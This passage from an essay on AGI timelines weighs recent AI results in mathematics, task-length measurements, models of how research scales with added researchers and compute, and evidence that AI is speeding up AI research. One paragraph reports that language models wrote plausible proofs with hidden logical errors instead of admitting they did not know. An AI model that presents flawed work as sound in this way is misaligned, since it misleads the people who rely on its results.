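Bloom picked problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Epoch AI reports that he estimated AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Solving two more for at most $300 each is therefore notable. The low percentage is also partly due to the selection, since the set contains only problems still open in August 2026, which excludes any that AI had already solved. Yet the 66 failures are evidence that a system that can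 solve nearly all of Tier 4 still can't routinely do new mathematics of this quality, at least on a small budget.

The budget may matter a great deal. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. OpenAI says that it can, and its proof constructs a vortex that tightens and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the result concerns statements C and D in the official formulation, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

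About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, this would cost $1.3 million, more than 4,000 times the budget for one Erdős problem. The Erdős result therefore doesn't show what the same methods would achieve with far more computing.

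The claim was still unsettled in the reports from September. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the problem as solved. International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. A Lean check is strong evidence that the steps are valid, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

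The origin of the proof is also disputed. OpenAI said it had stepped up its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. It later learned that their result concerned the forced Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, and acknowledged that they had reached that result first. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that mathematicians had circulated rumours about the proof's origins and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. A proof that relied on somebody else's central idea would be weaker evidence that AI systems can have such ideas.

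On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors. When Abram Demski asked language models to prove new theorems in 2025, they produced plausible proofs with a basic logical error somewhere, often because they assumed what they were supposed to prove. Newer models still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski guessed that this was mainly a fault of training, which rewards a model for answering the question even when it should admit that it doesn't know. Lean rejects invalid steps, so it solves the practical problem wherever somebody can formalise the proof, but it doesn't show whether the models have become more honest about the other proofs.

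These results do not settle Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts. In July 2023 a commenter suggested that, on his view, language models would not produce any new and useful concept within three years that an existing field widely adopted, for example one used by more than a tenth of the people in the field. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, except for marginal cases in which a model had only helped. By the deadline, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* said that AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, but solving a problem need not introduce a concept. The prediction seems to have held, though a concept from early 2026 would have had only a few months to spread.

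### Research and long tasks

Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell whether an AI system has done something original, because somebody has to judge the work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

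This fits the sceptics' view that models are good at well-defined work but poor at knowing what is worth finding out. But two papers are a very small sample, and Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra might do better.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something more basic, which is how long a task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t is

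P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls off with length. The model's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, against about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, although a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

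METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and the formula shows why. If β is 1 and every task takes an hour, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete 95 per cent of the tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon would complete 99 per cent. On 50 tasks, that is a difference of about two failures, which luck or a couple of faulty tasks could easily produce. To tell the models apart, METR would need many tasks long enough that both models often fail them, and such tasks are expensive to create and time.

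The record up to that point is evidence against the prediction that models would stay stuck on short tasks. It is weaker evidence about messier work, because the tasks measured have definite success conditions, and developers can train models on tasks of that kind.

### Learning on the job

The sceptics' claims about learning after training are the least tested part of their case. GPT-5.6 Sol lost what it had worked out about a game when the ARC harness discarded the text, which illustrates the weakness of relying on context. Better context management preserves the text for longer.

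It is unclear how long a model can rely on notes and summaries. A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person about 20 minutes at most, and the Navier–Stokes effort lasted only 88 hours. An employee learns for months or years, and much of what they learn is hard to put into notes. Success over a few days doesn't show that summaries of summaries would still preserve what matters after a year. Even if they didn't, developers might not need a fundamentally new idea, since periodic retraining might be enough.

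Evidence on sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example, is mixed because the term covers two abilities. One is a trained model's ability to master a new task with little experience. Astra did well on this, needing on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The other is the ability to learn efficiently from the start, which is the subject of Benson-Tilsen's prediction about 300 times less data. He thinks training procedures that learn poorly from each example tend not to keep improving without limit.

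His prediction appears to have held. But if Demski is right that developers have found it easier to collect more data, the lack of such a system is weak evidence that building one would take a new idea.

### Whether unpublished ideas closed the gaps

When a gap closes, an outsider usually can't tell whether the existing method was enough or the developer added something new and kept it secret. *GPT-6 Astra* describes OpenAI's model as the result of years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which fits either explanation. The memory settings are an unusually clear case because ARC Prize tested the same model with and without them. Nobody outside OpenAI can make a similar comparison for whatever separates Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol.

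The gap on ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, the one on ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and the one on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. Even if secret ideas closed the last of these gaps, laboratories found and used them quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a need for decades of serial research on that particular ability. But the idea behind a sudden improvement may be much older than the model, so release dates can make the research look faster than it was. Chollet pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 at research on something like o3's method, eighteen months before o3's result.

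In a 2023 comment on Benson-Tilsen's essay, Vladimir Nesov argued that when researchers have many new parts to tinker with, they can find further advances by intuition and experiment, without understanding much. He said the chance that this wave of progress reaches AGI should start to fall once scaling stops producing new abilities or becomes too expensive, or once a year or two passes without a significant breakthrough. Benson-Tilsen replied that the wave was special but that this was "a very far cry" from being clearly on the way to AGI. Progress in 2025 and 2026 gave little sign that scaling had stopped producing new abilities or that a year or two had passed without a significant breakthrough.

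His complaint that precise tests tend to be short and easy to mark still applies, and if he is right, the closed gaps are a biased sample of all the gaps. Chollet proposed a test in 2024 that partly avoids this problem. Under his test, AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. ARC Prize says it is now considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Few members of the public could do either in a 20-minute session. It may be getting difficult to invent short puzzles with a definite answer that people find easy and the best models find hard.

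## How far capabilities research can be divided or sped up

AGI could be close even if important ideas are still missing, provided researchers can find them quickly. Laboratories can hire more people, and they now use AI systems to do part of the research. How much either helps depends on how much of the work is serial.

### Two models of adding researchers

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program could run on several processors, and people now apply his reasoning to research. Suppose that a fraction s of the work is serial and that N workers can share the rest perfectly. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up over a single worker as

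S(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

If 20 per cent of the work is serial, 100 workers finish it 4.8 times as fast as one. No number of workers can finish it more than 5 times as fast, because adding workers doesn't shorten the serial fifth. The same limit applies to Benson-Tilsen's example of a program with one slow part.

Economists who study growth usually use a gentler formula:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × L^λ.

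A is the quality of a technology, in this case AI algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. Economists usually set λ below one because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 0.5, having 100 times as many researchers makes progress 10 times as fast.

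The other exponent, φ, describes whether ideas get harder to find. If φ is below one, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. With φ and λ both at 0.5, a laboratory whose algorithms have become four times as good needs four times as many researchers to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

| Increase in researchers | Speed-up under Amdahl's law, 20 per cent serial | Speed-up with λ = 0.5 |
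|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 5.0 | 100 |

The models give nearly the same result for a tenfold increase, so it is hard to tell which is right from the record of a laboratory that has grown tenfold. For a 10,000-fold increase, their results differ by a factor of 20. No laboratory could hire that many people, but one might be able to run that many AI systems.

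Trammell objects that, under the economists' formula, research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers take part. He adds a ceiling on its speed that depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents on a single project. Unlike the limit in Amdahl's law, this ceiling can rise, and the effect of automating research depends on how fast it rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of artificial researchers, the ceiling has no effect. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates without limit but less quickly. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied which of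 these to expect.

### What makes the steps serial

Training adjusts a network in small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so extra chips shorten a run only up to a point. If a full run takes three months and researchers want to try four designs, each based on what they learned from the previous run, the four runs take a year, however many researchers there are. Reinforcement learning on long tasks adds a further delay, because nobody can score the whole of a ten-hour attempt until it ends.

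Researchers choose each experiment based on the results of the last one. They could avoid waiting for those results by testing every possibility at once, but this soon requires too many runs. Ten yes-or-no design choices, made one after another, take ten rounds of experiments. Testing every combination at once takes one round but 1,024 runs, and for thirty choices it takes more than a billion. In practice, researchers guess which possibilities they can skip, and better guesses reduce both the time and the number of chips they need.

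People also need time to absorb a concept before they can build on it, which is part of why Soares thought that some fields had to wait for a new generation. This limit should matter less for AI systems, although one copy of a model still has to form a concept before the others can receive it. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same parameters and context as existing ones, and can read one another's code and experiment logs without years of education. He therefore expects that replacing people with AI systems could cause a large, one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

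### Compute as a separate limit

A laboratory can also run out of chips for experiments. It can buy more chips, unlike serial time, but in the short run the two shortages have much the same effect. The chip shortage matters less if careful thought can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They replace L in the growth formula with a combination of research compute K and labour L:

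F(K, L) = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above one, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below one, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research however much labour there is. (When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

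If γ is 0.2 and a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute, its research effort rises 67-fold when σ is 2, 40-fold when σ is 1, and only 4.8-fold when σ is 0.5. The last figure matches the earlier one from Amdahl's law because, when σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with compute in place of the serial work.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if a firm buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are probably good substitutes.

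They then tried a second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a firm can run near the size of its largest models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages.

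The choice between these versions depends on whether small experiments can predict results at larger scale. Some can. Khatri and colleagues, for example, predicted the second half of a reinforcement learning run from the first. But the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so small experiments would have understated it.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per firm per year, and some of the data were poor. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate is that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate in particular. The study shows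 how much depends on σ but does not establish its value.

The value of σ also affects whether a "software-only intelligence explosion" is possible, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below one, this can happen only if φ is above one. But in that case human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

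### More workers and faster workers

AI researchers could be both faster and more numerous than human researchers. These advantages have different effects, because a faster researcher also finishes serial thinking sooner. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares the two advantages using three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

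NormalCorp resembles a future leading laboratory and has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than NormalCorp's median employee, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all as good as the best human researchers, and 50 years. It represents a real laboratory that runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed for one year.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to achieve everything SlowCorp did. He argues that if losing time, people and talent slows progress this much, gaining them should speed it up by a similar amount. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times.

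Greenblatt and Lifland account for crowding by using an exponent of 0.7 when a workforce grows from 800 to 4,000 and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000, so each change multiplies output by a little over three. With an exponent of 0.3, having 2,500 times as many researchers working at human speed would multiply a laboratory's output by about 10, while the same total labour from 50 times as many researchers, each working 50 times as fast, would multiply it by about 160. Neither figure takes compute into account. Greenblatt's guess is much lower, presumably because AutomatedCorp has no more total compute than NormalCorp.

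Faster researchers must still wait for their experiments. For someone who thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a three-month training run is like waiting more than twelve years. They could plan or work on something else in the meantime. Greenblatt and Lifland exclude this complication by asking readers to ignore any difference in how long the companies' computations could run.

One objection is that laboratories already balance what they spend on people and chips, so losing much of either may slow research far more than gaining more would speed it up. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times more water on the same land would probably hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that compute for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in the roughly twelve years since the image recognition network AlexNet and had stayed useful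 throughout, so it would be odd if the balance held only in a narrow range.

A commenter on another copy of the essay, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, called this a straw man, arguing that the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which had not grown over that period. The same disagreement separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly and have no researchers above our median. A human laboratory would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. We should expect further gains from faster thought unless we have a particular reason to think the benefits stop at human speed. This is a good reply to anyone who simply assumes that present laboratories are near a limit. But the estimate for AutomatedCorp can't be more reliable than the tenfold figure for SlowCorp,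 which is itself a guess.

### More tokens and slightly more experiments

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much their AI systems add to research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.

If we treat tokens as research labour and experiments as output, these figures imply that output grows with labour raised to the power of about 0.1, so doubling the tokens would produce only 7 per cent more experiments. However, the amount of work per token varies, because agents may spend many tokens on dead ends or easy tasks. The number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, and one well-chosen experiment may be worth several poor ones. The comparison is therefore good evidence that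 token counts exaggerate AI's contribution, but much weaker evidence about how fast research is advancing.

In the October essay, Naam finds that many agents working in parallel get through more problems in a given time than a few do, but that their advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he grants that there is little experimental data so far.

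*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, by the company NTT Research, reports experiments that fit this pattern. Performance peaked at a certain number of agents and then fell, while the cost kept rising. With eight agents, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone, because the two models interpreted evidence differently. Trammell similarly thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

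Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they duplicate one another's work more than an equal number of people would. Developers may be able to fix this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many teams of agents relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that this would change as developers trained models to cooperate. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. But Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will persist, with more loss and repetition as a laboratory puts more agents on a problem.

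### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its own research. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make these ratings.

In a risk report that August, however, Anthropic said it did not believe its models were yet compressing two years of progress into one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people lead.

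OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, with people directing it, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Without that direction, agents often fail at much shorter tasks. In a November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents working alone completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent.

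The results also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so doing more of what agents are good at can't easily make up for what they do badly, and the tasks that only people can do increasingly hold back the rest. In this model, more efficient AI produces more work from each chip, while more capable AI also reduces the share of tasks that need a person.

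OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. A team that would give up 40 per cent of its people values the agents about as much as having two thirds more people. This is a substantial benefit, but far less than a hundredfold increase in labour.

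### Whether the improvement sustains itself

Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group of economists worked out how strong this loop must be to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Progress keeps accelerating if

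r × ε × c > 1.

The first factor, r, is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second, ε, is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point. The third, c, measures how much the ECI rises when algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 6.5.

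So ε has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Algorithms then also improve by about 15 per cent, which adds roughly one more point, and the cycle repeats.

To see whether AI had reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model had not sped up research at all. Anthropic's staff more recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, each point gained leads to only a little over half a point more, so the gains fade out.

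Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because it relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are exaggerated. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gains over the same 16 points were that size, each point would add about 2 to 4 per cent, and the loop would be three and a half to seven times too weak to sustain itself. This is not far from the September estimate in Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger.

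Cunningham and colleagues expect ε to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over the past therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Such an acceleration may also be temporary. If AI improves only some of the algorithms a system needs, the others will come to account for most of the cost, and the acceleration will stop.

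The calculation may also leave out an important benefit, better experimental research taste, which is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. A system with better taste learns more from the same chips, which can help make up for a shortage of compute. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates that in recent models this advantage doubles every 4.6 ECI points, or grows by about 16 per cent per point. The overall benefit to research is smaller, because it applies only to the share of spending that goes on experiments directed by AI.

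*TasteVal* also put its estimate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In 88 per cent of simulations, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the one before. With the earlier estimate of about 8 points per doubling, this happened in 51 per cent. But *TasteVal* measures only some components of research taste and assumes the recent rate of improvement continues, so the 88 per cent should not be read as the probability of such an acceleration.

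### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR published the most direct evidence in November 2026, after investigating Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez says the evidence included test scores for every model Anthropic had built, among them three unreleased models that were better than any public model.

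METR ruled out extra training compute as the cause. It concluded that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this figure from the public version, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

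Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration: research must progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that Anthropic has probably already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

The finding counters part of Naam's case, since a low ratio of experiments to tokens evidently doesn't prevent a large speed-up. It also suggests that AI has sped up research by more than it has sped up overall progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI's help with research does not directly supply more chips or data, so research has to speed up by more than double for overall progress to double. For example, if half of normal progress comes from research and half from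 growth in compute, research must contribute three times as much as before to double the total. With λ at 0.5, this would take nine times as much research labour.

METR's data reportedly show progress becoming about twice as fast around October 2025. Such a doubling is compatible with a strict serial limit. Under Amdahl's law, a laboratory whose work is one fifth serial could reach two or even four times its original pace, but never more than five times. A single doubling also differs from the continually rising pace that Cunningham and colleagues' condition describes. Cotra's calculation that superintelligence could arrive within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles to faster progress in the coming year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting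 this finding.

METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to test, and missing ideas may not show up there. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at improving algorithms against benchmarks while remaining less useful for major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new surroundings. They add that a system built for narrow improvements might still find such a breakthrough. METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make very large contributions to the essential stages of training on its own.

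The speed-up matters less for missing ideas if it does not extend to the search for them. In the earlier illustration, where researchers must find three ideas in order and each takes ten years on average, the chance of having all three within ten years was 8 per cent. If AI doubles the pace of that search, which is about the most that Benson-Tilsen expects, the chance rises to 32 per cent. But if AI only speeds up programming and routine experiments, while the ideas depend on a kind of thinking AI does not yet help with, the chance stays close to 8 per cent.

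## What each view predicts about timelines

Suppose that two things have to happen before anyone can build AGI. Effective compute has to reach the level that AGI needs, and researchers have to find the last insight they are missing. Both kinds of progress go on at the same time, so AGI arrives at the later of the two dates. If C is the number of years until there is enough effective compute, and I is the number of years until somebody finds the last insight, then the number of years until AGI is

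T = max(C, I).

The prosaic claim removes the second date. If no insight is missing, I is zero and T equals C.

An Epoch AI review of forecasting models describes an earlier model with this structure, which predicts when people will be able to simulate a whole human brain. Its author separately estimated when there would be enough computing power, enough money, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience, then took the latest of the four dates.

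### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the gap in compute, which comes from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed that training an AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Suppose that developers have just reached the 20 per cent level.

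If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a gap of size G closes in

C = log G / log g

years. A gap of 10,000 therefore closes in 4 years at tenfold yearly growth, and in about 8.4 years at threefold growth.

Now suppose that three insights are missing, that researchers can look for each only after finding the one before, and that each takes 4 years on average. Finding all three will take 12 years on average. By the Erlang formula given earlier, the chance of finding them all within 5 years is 13 per cent.

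Someone undecided between the two views can average their predictions. With tenfold growth, the chance of AGI within 5 years is 100 per cent if the prosaic view is right and 13 per cent if the serial view is right, so giving the two views even odds makes it 57 per cent. The table shows how this figure changes with the odds and the number of missing insights.

| Chance that the prosaic view is right | 1 insight missing otherwise | 2 insights | 3 insights | 5 insights |
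|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 42% | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 86% | 68% | 57% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 91% | 90% |

The number of missing insights greatly affects a sceptic's timeline but hardly affects that of somebody confident in the prosaic view. A sceptic who thinks only one insight is missing, as Byrnes thinks possible, expects AGI nearly as soon as a believer in the prosaic view does. The growth rate of compute matters even more. At threefold growth, every figure in the table becomes zero because compute is insufficient for the first 8.4 years.

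The example is too tidy in one respect, since nobody knows the size of the gap. If C is uncertain too, and independent of I, then

P(T ≤ t) = P(C ≤ t) × P(I ≤ t).

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that compute suffices within 5 years. The chance of AGI by then is 60 per cent on the prosaic view and 8 per cent on the serial view with three insights. Someone who considers the two views equally likely would put it at 34 per cent. If 5 years pass without AGI, that person should lower the chance that the prosaic view is right from 50 to about 30 per cent. The failure counts against the prosaic view but doesn't refute it, because the compute gap may have been larger than expected.

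The two dates are unlikely to be independent. Epoch AI makes the same criticism of the brain simulation model, since better scanners would also speed up neuroscience. In AI, more compute helps researchers find ideas, and some ideas reduce the compute that AGI needs. Effective compute already includes gains from better algorithms, so a forecaster who adds a separate wait for insights risks counting the same idea twice.

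There may be more than one route to AGI, and AGI will arrive by whichever finishes first. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on these grounds against a forecast of AGI in the 2050s. He thought that if current methods would take that long, people working hard on alternatives would probably find a new paradigm first. Each route is finished only when both its research and its scaling are done, but a new idea could open a route that needs little or no further scaling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that current methods would certainly reach AGI in 30 years, and that a single idea with an average wait of 10 years would make it possible with today's chips. There is then a 95 per cent chance that the idea comes first. An insight can therefore bring AGI forward, even though waiting for one can also delay it.

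### The shape of each forecast

The two views also differ in how they spread probability over the years. In the example with three insights, the chance of having them all is 13 per cent after 5 years, 46 per cent after 10 and 88 per cent after 20. The most likely time to find the last one is about 8 years from now. If we are also unsure how long an insight takes, the forecast spreads much further. For example, if the average wait for each insight is equally likely to be 4 years or 20, the chance of finding all three within 20 years drops from 88 to 48 per cent.

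On the prosaic view, the probability of AGI arriving in a given year depends on how fast effective compute is growing. Each tenfold increase is another chance to reach the amount AGI needs, and developers get through these increases faster now than they will after growth slows. Suppose AGI needs somewhere between the current amount of effective compute and a trillion times as much, with each of the 12 tenfold steps equally likely to be the one that reaches it. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year for 4 years and then doubles each year. The chance of AGI is then about 8.3 per cent a year for the first 4 years. After that, each tenfold step takes 3.3 years, so the chance falls to 2.5 per cent a year.

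In this case, a third of the probability falls in the first 4 years and only a tenth in the next 4. Someone confident that the gap is no larger than 10,000 puts all of the probability in the first 4 years. This is why people who expect AGI to be prosaic often expect it either fairly soon or much later.

People who weigh several opinions get a mixture of these shapes. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* reported that deferring to others makes their forecast somewhat wider and its median later, but also raises the probability they give to very short timelines.

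### When growth in compute will slow

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which multiply to about 10.7.

Much of the first factor comes from spending, which cannot keep growing at its current rate for long. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77 per cent above the previous year's $410 billion. Five more years of that growth would bring it to about $12.5 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of world output in 2025. Investors would need to see enormous returns well before then to keep funding it.

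The timing of physical limits is harder to predict. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays from serial steps within a training run. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Companies may still decide that runs of this size aren't worth the money.

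The philosopher Toby Ord expects an "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his series about AI and compute. Growth in training compute may have slowed earlier. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times the compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times more than the one before. Capabilities still kept rising because of reasoning models.

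If spending levels off, algorithmic progress could still triple effective compute every year, as it does now. But on the intermediate view, many algorithmic gains depend on experiments that need more compute, so slower growth in compute would soon slow algorithmic progress too. AI systems that speed up research could counteract this. It is therefore easier to predict that the present rate of growth will end than to predict what rate will follow.

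For these reasons, the prosaic claim does not imply a near date by itself. The claim is that no fundamental idea is missing, which leaves the size of the gap open. If growth again is tenfold a year for 4 years and twofold a year afterwards, a 10,000-fold gap closes in 4 years, a hundred-million-fold gap in about 17, and a trillion-fold gap in about 31. All three are consistent with prosaic AGI. In most cases in the worked example, the serial view would put AGI less than 31 years away if compute were not the obstacle.

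### Forecasts from compute

People have been forecasting AGI from compute for decades. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers' speed with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1988 he predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

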